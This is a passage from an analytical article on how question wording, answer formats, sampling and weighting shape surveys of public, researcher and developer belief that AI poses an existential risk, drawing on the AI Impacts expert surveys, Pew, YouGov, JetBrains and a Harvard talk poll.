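Climate change made up the same share of answers in both formats, but AI's share almost tripled when people saw it on a list. This would make sense if everyone already has climate change in mind and many people need a reminder about AI. The calculation is rough because the surveys sampled different groups of people in different years, and YouGov's categories weren't identical.

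The number of answers allowed can matter even more than prompting. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities gave Americans a list and asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, and 4% chose AI. More than twice as many people in Britain, 9%, named AI without any prompt, probably in large part because they could give three answers, though the two countries may also differ.

None of these percentages shows how many people think AI could cause extinction. The median respondent in Rethink Priorities' US poll on the CAIS statement put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at around 15%. But when the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, asked Americans, in an open question, to name the three most likely causes of extinction, only about 7% mentioned AI. Evidently, many people who would give AI a sizeable probability when asked about it either put other dangers first or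 don't think of it.

The limit of three answers can also create misleading differences between groups. In Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party had not raised the subject in its manifesto. Rethink Priorities had no firm explanation but suggested that these voters might have had room for AI among their three answers because they named climate change much less often than others did. Similarly, if mobile developers in a survey cared less about algorithmic bias than data scientists did, more of them might pick superhuman AI from a short list, even if they feared it no more than the data scientists did.

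### Undercounting and prompting

The main objection to open questions is that they undercount people who hold a view but rank it second, or who would have agreed with it if asked. In the London survey, the words "one thing" made this worse. Rethink Priorities reduced the problem by asking for three answers, but acknowledges that its method still misses risks people don't think of spontaneously, even those they would call likely if asked.

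One objection to lists and direct questions is that they plant the idea of a risk. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who objected to the assumptions behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argued in Scientific American that merely asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, and he declined after reading the questions. On this view, an open question is fairer because respondents decide for themselves what matters, and a fear they report only after a prompt may be weak evidence of concern.

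Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons why more people chose AI from YouGov's list than named it unprompted, and calls both speculative. People may never have considered AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it, in which case the list creates some of the concern it measures. Or they may have already thought of AI but not mentioned it for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a list would reassure them that it was an acceptable answer. The open question would then have missed concern that already existed.

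A list of risks is less likely to introduce software developers than the general public to the idea that AI might end humanity, because almost anyone who works with AI has already heard it. The list could still remind developers of the idea, or give them the impression that the company behind the survey takes the danger seriously. Embarrassment about raising it unprompted may matter more, because developers who talk about Skynet risk ridicule. A developer's failure to mention extinction when asked an open question is therefore weak evidence of disbelief. Developers who leave it out are probably more often ranking it below other risks than unaware of it.

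Surveys can avoid making risks compete by having people rate each one separately. In an October 2025 study, Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychology research and tools, asked 403 participants to rate 16 common concerns about AI from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Participants saw the concerns one at a time in random order. But they also saw information about each concern before rating it, so this method prompts people even more strongly than a list does.

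A survey can use both methods if it puts the open question first, since nobody can give an unprompted answer after reading a list of 16 dangers. Suppose 3% of developers put existential risk first in the open question, and 40% rated themselves very concerned about it once the survey had raised it. A company that published only one of these numbers could make the same developers look indifferent or alarmed.

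## Asking for a probability instead of agreement

People who agree that AI poses an existential risk can have very different probabilities in mind, which researchers can learn by asking for a number.

Respondents to a probability question estimate only how likely the catastrophe is, and readers of the results decide how likely it must be to count as a threat. The question also has no midpoint and no statement that people might agree with out of habit.

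Asking for a probability has its own problems. Most people rarely put a percentage on anything, they tend to pick round numbers, and a very small chance is awkward to write as a percentage. A precise number can also be attached to a vague claim, as in the September 2026 CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Taken literally, that is the chance that AI could kill everyone, which is different from the chance that it will.

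### Why the main experiment used AI researchers

None of the developer surveys published a probability of extinction or compared different wordings of a question asking for one. The best-documented wording experiment on extinction among technical people is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

AI Impacts wanted forecasts, so it asked AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that familiarity with the technology and its past progress helps researchers make educated guesses, though few of them have any training in forecasting. Researchers are also easier to sample than developers, since nobody has a comparable list of the world's programmers. Research papers name their authors and often include an email address, so a survey team can write to everyone who published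 at certain conferences.

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal the year before. It found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round covered two of the conferences and got 738 responses, a rate of 17%. AI Impacts describes the 2016 rate only as "somewhat higher" than in 2023.

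The group tried to avoid attracting only people who worry about AI. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It first offered $50 to one small random sample and nothing to another. The paid sample had a higher response rate, so the group offered everyone the money.

The 2023 round appears to be the latest with published results. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote that the 2024 results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that policy preference whether they put the risk at 3% or at 90%.

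### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2016, the survey asked only about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

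"Extremely bad" could cover disasters that humanity survives, so Grace added two direct questions about extinction in 2022 and a third in 2023. In each, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and in 2023 about half of the respondents got the general version and a quarter got each of the other two.

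| Version | Cause named in the question | 2022 | 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) | 51% |
| With a deadline | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 answers) | 41% |

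The shares in the last column come from the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

The 100-year deadline lowered the mean answer surprisingly little, from 16.2% to 14.4%. Some drop makes sense, because a catastrophe within 100 years is less likely than one at any time. But the mean with the deadline was still 89% of the mean without it, so researchers who saw a danger seem to have placed most of it within the next century.

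### Why the narrower event got a higher number

The result for loss of control looks impossible. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could end humanity, and there are others, such as people using an obedient AI to build a weapon. Therefore:

P(catastrophe through loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances)

Yet the median for the narrower event was 10% in 2022, compared with 5% for the broader one, and the same thing happened in 2023. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

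Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result weird and suggested that it arose because different people answered the two questions and the middle of the group happened to be close to the line between 5% and 10%. People like round numbers, so many answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%. The median is the middle answer, so it jumps from 5% to 10% once about half of the group answers 10% or more. In 2023, 47% gave an answer of 10% or more to the general version and 51% to the version about loss of control. That four-point difference doubled the median, and in groups of this size chance alone could produce a difference of almost five points.

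The means suggest that chance is not the whole explanation. In 2023 they differed by 3.2 points. The answers had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 23 points for the general version and 26 for loss of control, which gives this margin of error for the difference:

1.96 × √(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 2.3 points

In 2022, estimates were 4.8 points higher when the question mentioned loss of control, but the groups were so small that the margin of error was 5.4 points. The 2023 round repeated the result with far more people, so the mention probably did raise the estimates somewhat.

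The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this kind of error the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story can seem more likely than the broader event that includes it. "Human inability to control" AI suggests a way the catastrophe could happen, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of one themselves. Naming nuclear weapons seems to have had a similar effect in YouGov's 2023 poll.

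### Median, mean and share above a threshold

Most researchers gave low numbers and a few gave very high ones, so the choice of summary matters a great deal. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%. A journalist could accurately report any of these:

- The median estimate is 5%.
- The mean estimate is 16.2%.
- 40% of researchers see at least a 10% chance.
- 90% of researchers see some chance.

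The two most pessimistic people account for about three quarters of the mean. If both changed their answers to 10%, the mean would fall to 6.2% but the median would stay at 5%. A few extreme answers can therefore shift the mean substantially, and the median may not reflect a real change among the people who worry most.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, so it didn't reflect either drop.

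Writers citing the 2023 survey have used all three kinds of summary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome as support for a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. But 38% is a minority, and the 58% who gave at least a 5% chance would have supported the argument better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the mean from the version with a deadline, 14.4%. Kestin and Soares report both the median (5%) and the mean (16.2%) from the general version, which they adapted for their Harvard audience by adding a note with the word "unimpeded". A reader who saw these figures separately might think they came from different surveys.

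### How reports changed the 5%

The median of 5% is the middle answer when the researchers' answers are ranked from lowest to highest. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns that it doesn't mean "about 5% of people expect extremely bad outcomes", but some writers have read it that way. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, described the 2016 round as a survey of experts "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome".

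That happens to be close. If "predicted" means giving a probability of at least 50%, the true figure was 3% in 2016. It had risen to 9% by 2022, so the same mistake would have understated the number of pessimists by almost half. The mistake also leaves out everyone who gave 10% or 20%, who made up a large part of the sample.

The researchers' answers ranged from zero to near certainty. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented their median answer, 5%, as a figure they agreed on. The article also applied the 5% to AI becoming "uncontrollable", but the version of the question about losing control had a median of 10%.

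Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* did the opposite and turned probabilities into agreement. It reported that nearly 58% of the researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". Those researchers had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but they hadn't agreed with any such statement. Someone who answered 2% also thinks that AI *could* cause a catastrophe, so Semafor had in effect set a 5% cut-off for agreement without telling its readers. It also wrote that a majority saw "a 5% chance", when the majority had answered 5% or more.

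The Gizmodo and Semafor headlines also simplify the outcome the survey asked about. The direct questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts admits that nobody can tell how the answers divide between the two. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind. "Wipe out humanity" may therefore describe only a small part of what worried the surveyed researchers.

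### Percentages and "1 in X"

A percentage is a poor format for very small risks. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in a million would have to type 0.0001%, and many people would find 0% or 1% more natural. An answer of 0% would imply that extinction is impossible, and 1% is 10,000 times too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested another format on US college graduates. It first gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to state the risk from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who got the ordinary question. For example, a gap of exactly a million times would separate an answer of 5% from one of 1 in 20 million.

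This is by far the largest wording effect in this field, but two things changed at once. The examples may have reminded people how unlikely rare events can be, or the "1 in X" format may have made small numbers easier to write. The result doesn't show how much each change contributed, or which answer is closer to what people believe. Examples of rare events could push answers too low, and a percentage scale could push them too high.

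AI Impacts doubts that the effect explains its own results. Its best argument is that a researcher whose real guess is 0.0001% might round it to 0% or 1%, but would be unlikely to enter 5%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be rounded versions of a tiny number. Replacing some of the 0% and 1% answers with tiny fractions would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

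Some people may also have no definite number in mind and use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". If the question mentioned lightning strikes as a comparison, the same people might answer 1 in a million. AI Impacts replies that if that were the explanation, people who had thought more about the subject should give lower numbers, because they would have had more practice with rare events. They actually gave slightly higher numbers, with a median of 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to think about it, as Grace and colleagues themselves point out.

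Question format also affects AI researchers' answers on other topics. The 2023 survey asked some of them how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 50% chance of being feasible, and the combined answer was 17 years. It asked others for the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Training in mathematics evidently doesn't protect people from such effects, though this twofold difference is far smaller than a factor of a million.

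Measuring small probabilities takes more than one question format. The claim that many researchers gave 10% or more is fairly safe, but a 1% median for developers might reflect the question format as much as their beliefs.

### Criticism of the survey

Thomas Dietterich objected to questions that take high-level machine intelligence for granted. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

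His objection applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the three direct questions about extinction, which ask about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and don't assume that anyone will build such machines. If that assumption had inflated the results, the five-outcome question should have produced higher numbers. Its mean was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general extinction question, even though nearly everyone in the survey answered both kinds of question. As with lists of worries, respondents had to weigh the worst outcome against others, and dividing 100% among five outcomes perhaps led them to give it a lower probability.

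Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully before answering. Grace largely accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but still thinks they are useful. The survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk, which people used to deny. It can show this even if the forecasts are inaccurate, as long as researchers honestly reported what they think.

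Other critics thought the survey reached the wrong people. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that people were more likely to respond if they got less email or were keen to have their say, and that these would be "more junior people".

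AI Impacts looked up public information on 369 people who had answered its survey and 589 who hadn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average, but those who did respond held much the same views as respondents overall. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more, the figure was 48%.

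Some researchers also suspected that Open Philanthropy, which paid for the survey and has promoted work on existential risk from AI, had influenced the questions through its funding. Grace replied that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder. Much of the money went to paying respondents, and Grace thought it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to put it back in. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't really answer the milder charge that people who care about extinction will choose to ask about it. Grace says only that at least one survey should ask about it. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction.

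Nonresponse is a more serious problem, since 85% of the people invited didn't respond. AI Impacts reports that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. It also found that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so committed campaigners can't have produced that figure. But people can ignore a survey for other reasons. In 2024 the group gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the 12 who used it said they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to.

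One can work out how different the silent majority would have to be to change the result. Of those who answered, 57.8% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. For the median of everyone invited to be 5% or more, at least half of them must hold that view, so the share needed among non-respondents is:

(50 − 0.15 × 57.8) / 0.85 ≈ 49%

If fewer than 49% of the non-respondents would have answered 5% or more, the true median is lower than 5%. A nine-point difference between respondents and non-respondents is quite possible. The median might then be 2% or 3%, which would make the headline figure wrong but wouldn't eliminate the concern.

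### Turning probabilities into an agree share

An analyst can convert probability answers into a share who agree by choosing a cut-off. In the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey, 25% of researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence at zero, 48% put it at 10% or more, and 9% put it at 50% or more.

Now suppose that the same researchers had instead seen the statement "AI is an existential threat to humanity", with a neutral option. Their answers would depend on how they understood "threat":

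| How respondents read the statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a serious possibility: agree at 10% or more, disagree only at 0% | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| As a prediction: agree at 50% or more, disagree below 10% | 9% | 39% | 52% |

The researchers' estimates of the danger are the same in both rows. On the first reading, almost twice as many agree as disagree, while on the second, most disagree and fewer than one in ten agree.

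Real respondents wouldn't all use the same cut-off. If half of them agreed at 10% and the other half only at 50%, and their choice of cut-off had nothing to do with their estimates, the agree share would be about 29%:

0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 9 = 28.5%

An agreement item from the same year gives a rough idea of where the cut-off might lie. Grace and colleagues report that another team asked 327 researchers who study language and computing whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. For 36% of the AI Impacts respondents to agree, the cut-off would have to be between 10% and 50%, which is high for a statement that something is merely plausible. The two groups of researchers may have had different views, and the second question covered only this century. But some people evidently hesitate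 to agree with a statement about catastrophe even when they would give it a probability well above zero.

The same calculation shows that two surveys of developers and IT staff could get very different results even if their respondents held the same beliefs. On the 2022 distribution, a cut-off of just under 10% would produce the 49% that Spiceworks Ziff Davis found for an existential threat, and a cut-off between 10% and 50% would produce the 19% that JetBrains found for hostile AGI. Nobody has checked whether developers' estimates resemble those of AI researchers. If they do, the gap could come from the wording, since one survey asked about a threat and the other about something that will happen.

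## Who answers, and how the sample changes the result

Agreement with the CAIS statement can vary widely depending on who answers. When several teams put the statement to different groups, agreement ranged from about 40% to 96%.

| People asked | Date | Number | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults recruited through Prolific | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Chief information officers in Gartner's online community | Probably late 2023 | 114 | 67% |
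| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at Harvard, before a talk on extinction from AI | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| The same audience, after the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

YouGov polled the voters online for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for oversight of AI. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) gives a margin of error of 3.3 points, and the 70% appears in the Benton Institute's summary of the same release. Six weeks earlier, Rethink Priorities had found 59% agreement among US adults. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the answer options may explain it. Without the 12% who were neutral in the earlier poll, agreement there would have been 59 / (59 + 26) = 69%, so a format that drew fewer neutral answers could have closed the gap.

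Agreement among the undergraduates in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) was 30 points lower than among the voters. The difference in survey dates could explain the whole gap only if agreement had fallen by 30 points in about a year.

The undergraduates are also 53 points below the audience at the talk. Both Harvard surveys offered a neutral answer, so the scale can't be the reason. The surveys were nearly two years apart, or more, and concern grew among some Americans in that period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in 2026. If the students' agreement had risen by the same 19 points, it would have reached 59%, still 34 points below the audience's. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who chose to attend the talk.

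### The audience at the Harvard talk

The talk was about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so people knew what they were coming to hear. Harvard publicised the talk mainly to its own arts and sciences faculty and to the Harvard Book Store's mailing list. About 180 people came, of whom 129 answered a survey on their phones before the talk and 113 answered it afterwards. Kestin and Soares analysed the 89 who did both. About half of the 89 worked outside academia, 15% were retired and only four were undergraduates.

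Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

The rise from 93% to 96% amounts to two people. Agreement was already so high that it could hardly grow, so the change is easier to see in the share who agreed strongly, which rose from 73% to 85%.

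Kestin and Soares also asked the general question about extinction from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". That turns it into a question about one possible future. Suppose someone puts the risk at 50% if nobody restrains the companies and 10% if governments do, and thinks either equally likely:

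0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

This person would answer 50% at Harvard and 30% in the researchers' survey without any change of mind.

The answer format also differed, with researchers typing in a number and the audience choosing one of seven ranges. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". This was the middle option, which people with no firm view might choose. The audience's mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers.

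After the event, the median was 60–80% and the mean 56.9%. People who had heard less about the subject before were more likely to raise their estimates:

| Earlier familiarity with arguments about existential risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
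| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups started with similar estimates, so a higher starting point probably doesn't explain why the experts' estimates didn't rise as much. Newcomers may have heard more that was new to them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to engage with the counterarguments, though only two of the ten experts changed their answers.

The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk. Some people may have felt they ought to report more concern after listening to a speaker argue for an hour, even though the poll was anonymous. Respondents rated their own familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed what "a great deal" meant to them. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who analysed the results.

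Even at face value, the event raised the average estimate by only 6 points. The audience was already 34 points above the AI researchers before the talk. Wording and date account for some of that gap, but the makeup of the audience probably affected the result far more than the talk did.

### Selection bias in numbers

Selection bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't in the very thing it measures. If p is the true share who agree, and people who agree are r times as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey will show

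observed share = r × p / (r × p + 1 − p)

Suppose 20% of developers agree that AI is an existential threat, and they respond to a survey at twice the rate of the rest. The survey would then show about 33% agreement. For example, in a population of 10,000 developers, if 10% of the 2,000 who agree respond and 5% of the 8,000 others do, 200 of the 600 respondents agree.

A larger survey doesn't help. Asking a hundred times as many people would produce 60,000 responses and the same wrong figure of 33%, with a nominal margin of error of 0.4 points.

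| True agree share | If people who agree respond half as often | Twice as often | Four times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 57% | 73% |
| 60% | 43% | 75% | 86% |

The formula can also show how much selection would explain a gap between two surveys. Selection multiplies the odds of agreement, meaning the number who agree for each person who doesn't, by r, so dividing one survey's odds by the other's gives the r needed. The odds were 13.3 in the Harvard audience (93 to 7) and 2.3 among US voters (70 to 30). If the audience came from a population like the voters, people who agreed with the statement would have to be almost six times as likely to come and fill in both surveys, which is believable for an evening lecture about extinction. If it came from a population like the undergraduates, they would have to be 20 times as likely, so something besides selection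 on this one opinion probably contributed to the gap.

To explain the whole gap between the 49% that Spiceworks Ziff Davis found among IT professionals and the 19% that JetBrains found among developers, fear of AI would have to make people about four times as likely to respond. That seems unlikely for a survey about IT budgets, so the different statements remain the better explanation for most of the gap. Surveys about AI itself, such as the State of Web Dev AI survey, are more exposed to this kind of selection bias.

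### How JetBrains finds developers

According to its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025), JetBrains relied on social networks, its own channels and referrals to recruit survey respondents in 2023, and by 2025 had added Google, Reddit, the programmers' site dev.to and several Chinese platforms.

Each of these routes favours certain people. Developers who block advertisements won't see the paid invitations. The company's own channels reach people who already like its products, and a link that someone shares with colleagues tends to bring in people who work on similar things. In 2017, JetBrains dealt with the problem by leaving everyone from its own channels out of its reports. It now includes them and relies on weighting, which works in three stages:

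1. JetBrains starts with people who came through outside advertisements or referrals. It weights them so that each of 19 regions counts in proportion to its estimated number of professional developers.
2. It sets the combined share of students and unemployed people at 17% in every country, because it has no other estimate.
3. From this group it calculates, for each region, how many developers use each of more than 30 programming languages, how many use JetBrains products and how many have never heard of the company. It then adds the people from its own channels and from advertisements aimed at users of particular languages, and gives everyone a weight that makes the full sample match those shares.

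Many sets of weights would achieve this match, and JetBrains uses the one in which the weights vary least. Otherwise, a few respondents could each represent thousands of developers, and their personal opinions would have a large effect on the result.

An invented example shows what the last stage can do. Say that 60% of a sample use JetBrains products but only 30% of developers do, and that 10% of users and 30% of non-users fear hostile AI. The unweighted result is 18%. With the proper proportions it is 24%:

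0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24%

In 2025, JetBrains also multiplied its customers' share of responses by 0.9 to reduce the remaining bias towards them. In the same example, their share would drop from 30% to 27%, which would raise the result by only 0.6 points.

### Opinions that weighting cannot reach

Weighting works if the people who answer within each group have the same opinions as those who don't, so it fails if fear of AI itself affects who takes part. Suppose that 20% of developers in both France and India agree that AI poses an existential risk, and that those who agree respond at twice the rate of the rest. The survey will show 33% agreement in each country, so the average will be 33% whatever weight JetBrains gives to each.

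The company could remove this error only if it already knew how many of the world's developers fear AI, which is what the survey is meant to measure.

Random sampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The Pew Research Center, which surveys the US public, recruits people by writing to random home addresses. For McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 91% of the panel members Pew approached took part, but many others had dropped out along the way. Only 11% had answered the original recruitment survey, 73% of those had agreed to join the panel and 40% of those were still active:

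0.11 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.91 ≈ 3%

A low response rate distorts a survey's results more when people know the subject and decide whether to respond on that basis. Pew's response rate is lower than the 15% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but Pew's members joined a panel that covers many subjects, long before they saw any questions about AI. Their views on AI can't have had much to do with their decision to join.

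### Women, men and age

JetBrains reports that women were 5% of its survey respondents from 2021 to 2023 and 6% in 2024. It does not weight its results by gender.

This could matter because women tend to be more wary of AI than men. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were based in the United States and had published or presented at one of 21 AI conferences.

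| Answer | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| It will have a negative impact | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |

The difference between men and women is often larger among experts than among the public. One possible reason is that male and female experts work on different things. Pew's list of conferences ranged from technical research to fairness, ethics and finance, and people who study algorithmic bias may well be more pessimistic than people who design algorithms.

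Lack of experience with AI doesn't seem to be the main reason women are more sceptical of it. When Pew surveyed another 5,119 adults in February 2026, women were as likely as men to use chatbots, though men used them more often. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that women were still more sceptical about how AI would affect their lives.

The effect of having too few women in a sample is simple to estimate:

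change in the result = change in women's share of the sample × gap between women and men

If the share of women in a sample rose from 6% to 50%, the result would change by 0.44 times the gap between women and men. On the question of concern, women are 13 points higher than men among experts and 9 points higher among the public, so the result would rise by 4 to 6 points. If the same gaps applied to JetBrains' statement about hostile AGI, agreement would rise from 19% to between 23% and 25%. Reaching the 49% in the Spiceworks survey would require a gap of 68 points (30 / 0.44), far larger than any in Pew's data, with about 15% of men and 83% of women agreeing.

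Most developers are men, so an even split between men and women would also be the wrong target for a survey of developers. If women were 20% of the profession, the correction would be less than 2 points.

The balance of men and women matters more for the AI experts. Pew could not weight their answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the field, and 74% of those who responded were men. Overall, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. If men and women had counted equally, the figure would have been 49.5%, too low to support the headline "most AI experts are optimistic".

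Age, like gender, tends to make developers less concerned than the public. In most countries, 40% to 50% of JetBrains' respondents in 2024 were under 30. Among the US public, 39% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47% of those aged 30 to 49 and 59% of those aged 65 or over. If 45% of developers are under 30, the rest are aged 30 to 49, and both groups think like other Americans their age, then about 43% of developers would be more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of all adults. Youth may also partly explain why the Harvard undergraduates agreed with the CAIS statement less often than voters did.

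AI Impacts found a similar pattern when it reviewed US opinion polls. Optimism about AI was associated with being young, male and college-educated, as many programmers are. The poll questions were about AI in general, not extinction.

### Employers and seniority

In a Pew survey, 20% of experts said AI was "extremely" or "very" likely to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, compared with 35% of the public. Another 46% of experts called it unlikely. Most of the remaining 34% must have chosen "somewhat likely", so as many as 54% of experts may have seen major harm as at least somewhat likely.

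Two thirds of Pew's experts worked at universities and 21% at private companies. Those at companies probably have more in common with software developers, and they were somewhat less pessimistic, with 10% expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 17% at universities. The two groups differed more on trust, with 60% of university experts having little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies. When developers are asked whether AI companies can keep a dangerous system under control, they are often judging their own industry, and sometimes their own employer.

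The evidence on seniority is thin. Among AI experts aged 45 or over, 8% were more concerned than excited, half the share among younger experts. But the older experts were no more enthusiastic. Almost half were equally concerned and excited, compared with just over a third of the younger ones. Older AI experts don't necessarily hold senior jobs, and a manager in an IT department may have little in common with AI experts of any age.

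### Country

The most detailed comparison between countries involves students. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* collected 1,028 responses at China's two leading universities, Peking University and Tsinghua University, using questions modelled on Western polls. A summary of the *Survey* reports that 80% agreed AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits.

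Pew found that only 21% of Americans under 30 expected AI to have a positive impact on their country. Question format explains some of the difference between them and the Chinese students. Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative", which 39% of the young Americans did, while the Chinese students were asked whether they agreed with a favourable statement, which encourages people to agree. But 31% of the young Americans expected a negative impact, compared with 7.5% of the Chinese students, and format alone probably doesn't explain that difference.

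In an online discussion of the *Survey*, one of its authors pointed out that other polls in China had also found less concern than in the West. A reader questioned how directly the polls could be compared. Students at elite universities don't represent any country's population, and comparing them with a national US sample makes it hard to separate the effects of nationality, age and education.

Some evidence comes from outside the universities. The Jamestown Foundation cites a poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, in which 27.4% of respondents in China supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 5.65% supported a pause in all research on large models. About a third therefore supported some kind of pause, compared with the 57% to 61%, depending on the wording, who supported a six-month pause in YouGov's US poll of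 April 2023. However, 91% of the Chinese respondents wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance, which suggests that they did care about the risks.

Differences between countries could explain part of the gap between the developer and IT surveys. The published Spiceworks results cover North America and Europe, while JetBrains surveyed developers worldwide and weighted them by region. If developers in China and elsewhere in Asia worry less about hostile AI, including them lowered the 19% figure. Recalculating it from the raw data for only North America and Europe would show whether this happened.

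### Familiarity with AI safety

People who know more about AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, tend to worry more about the risks. The evidence for this among technical people comes mainly from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with graduate training in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

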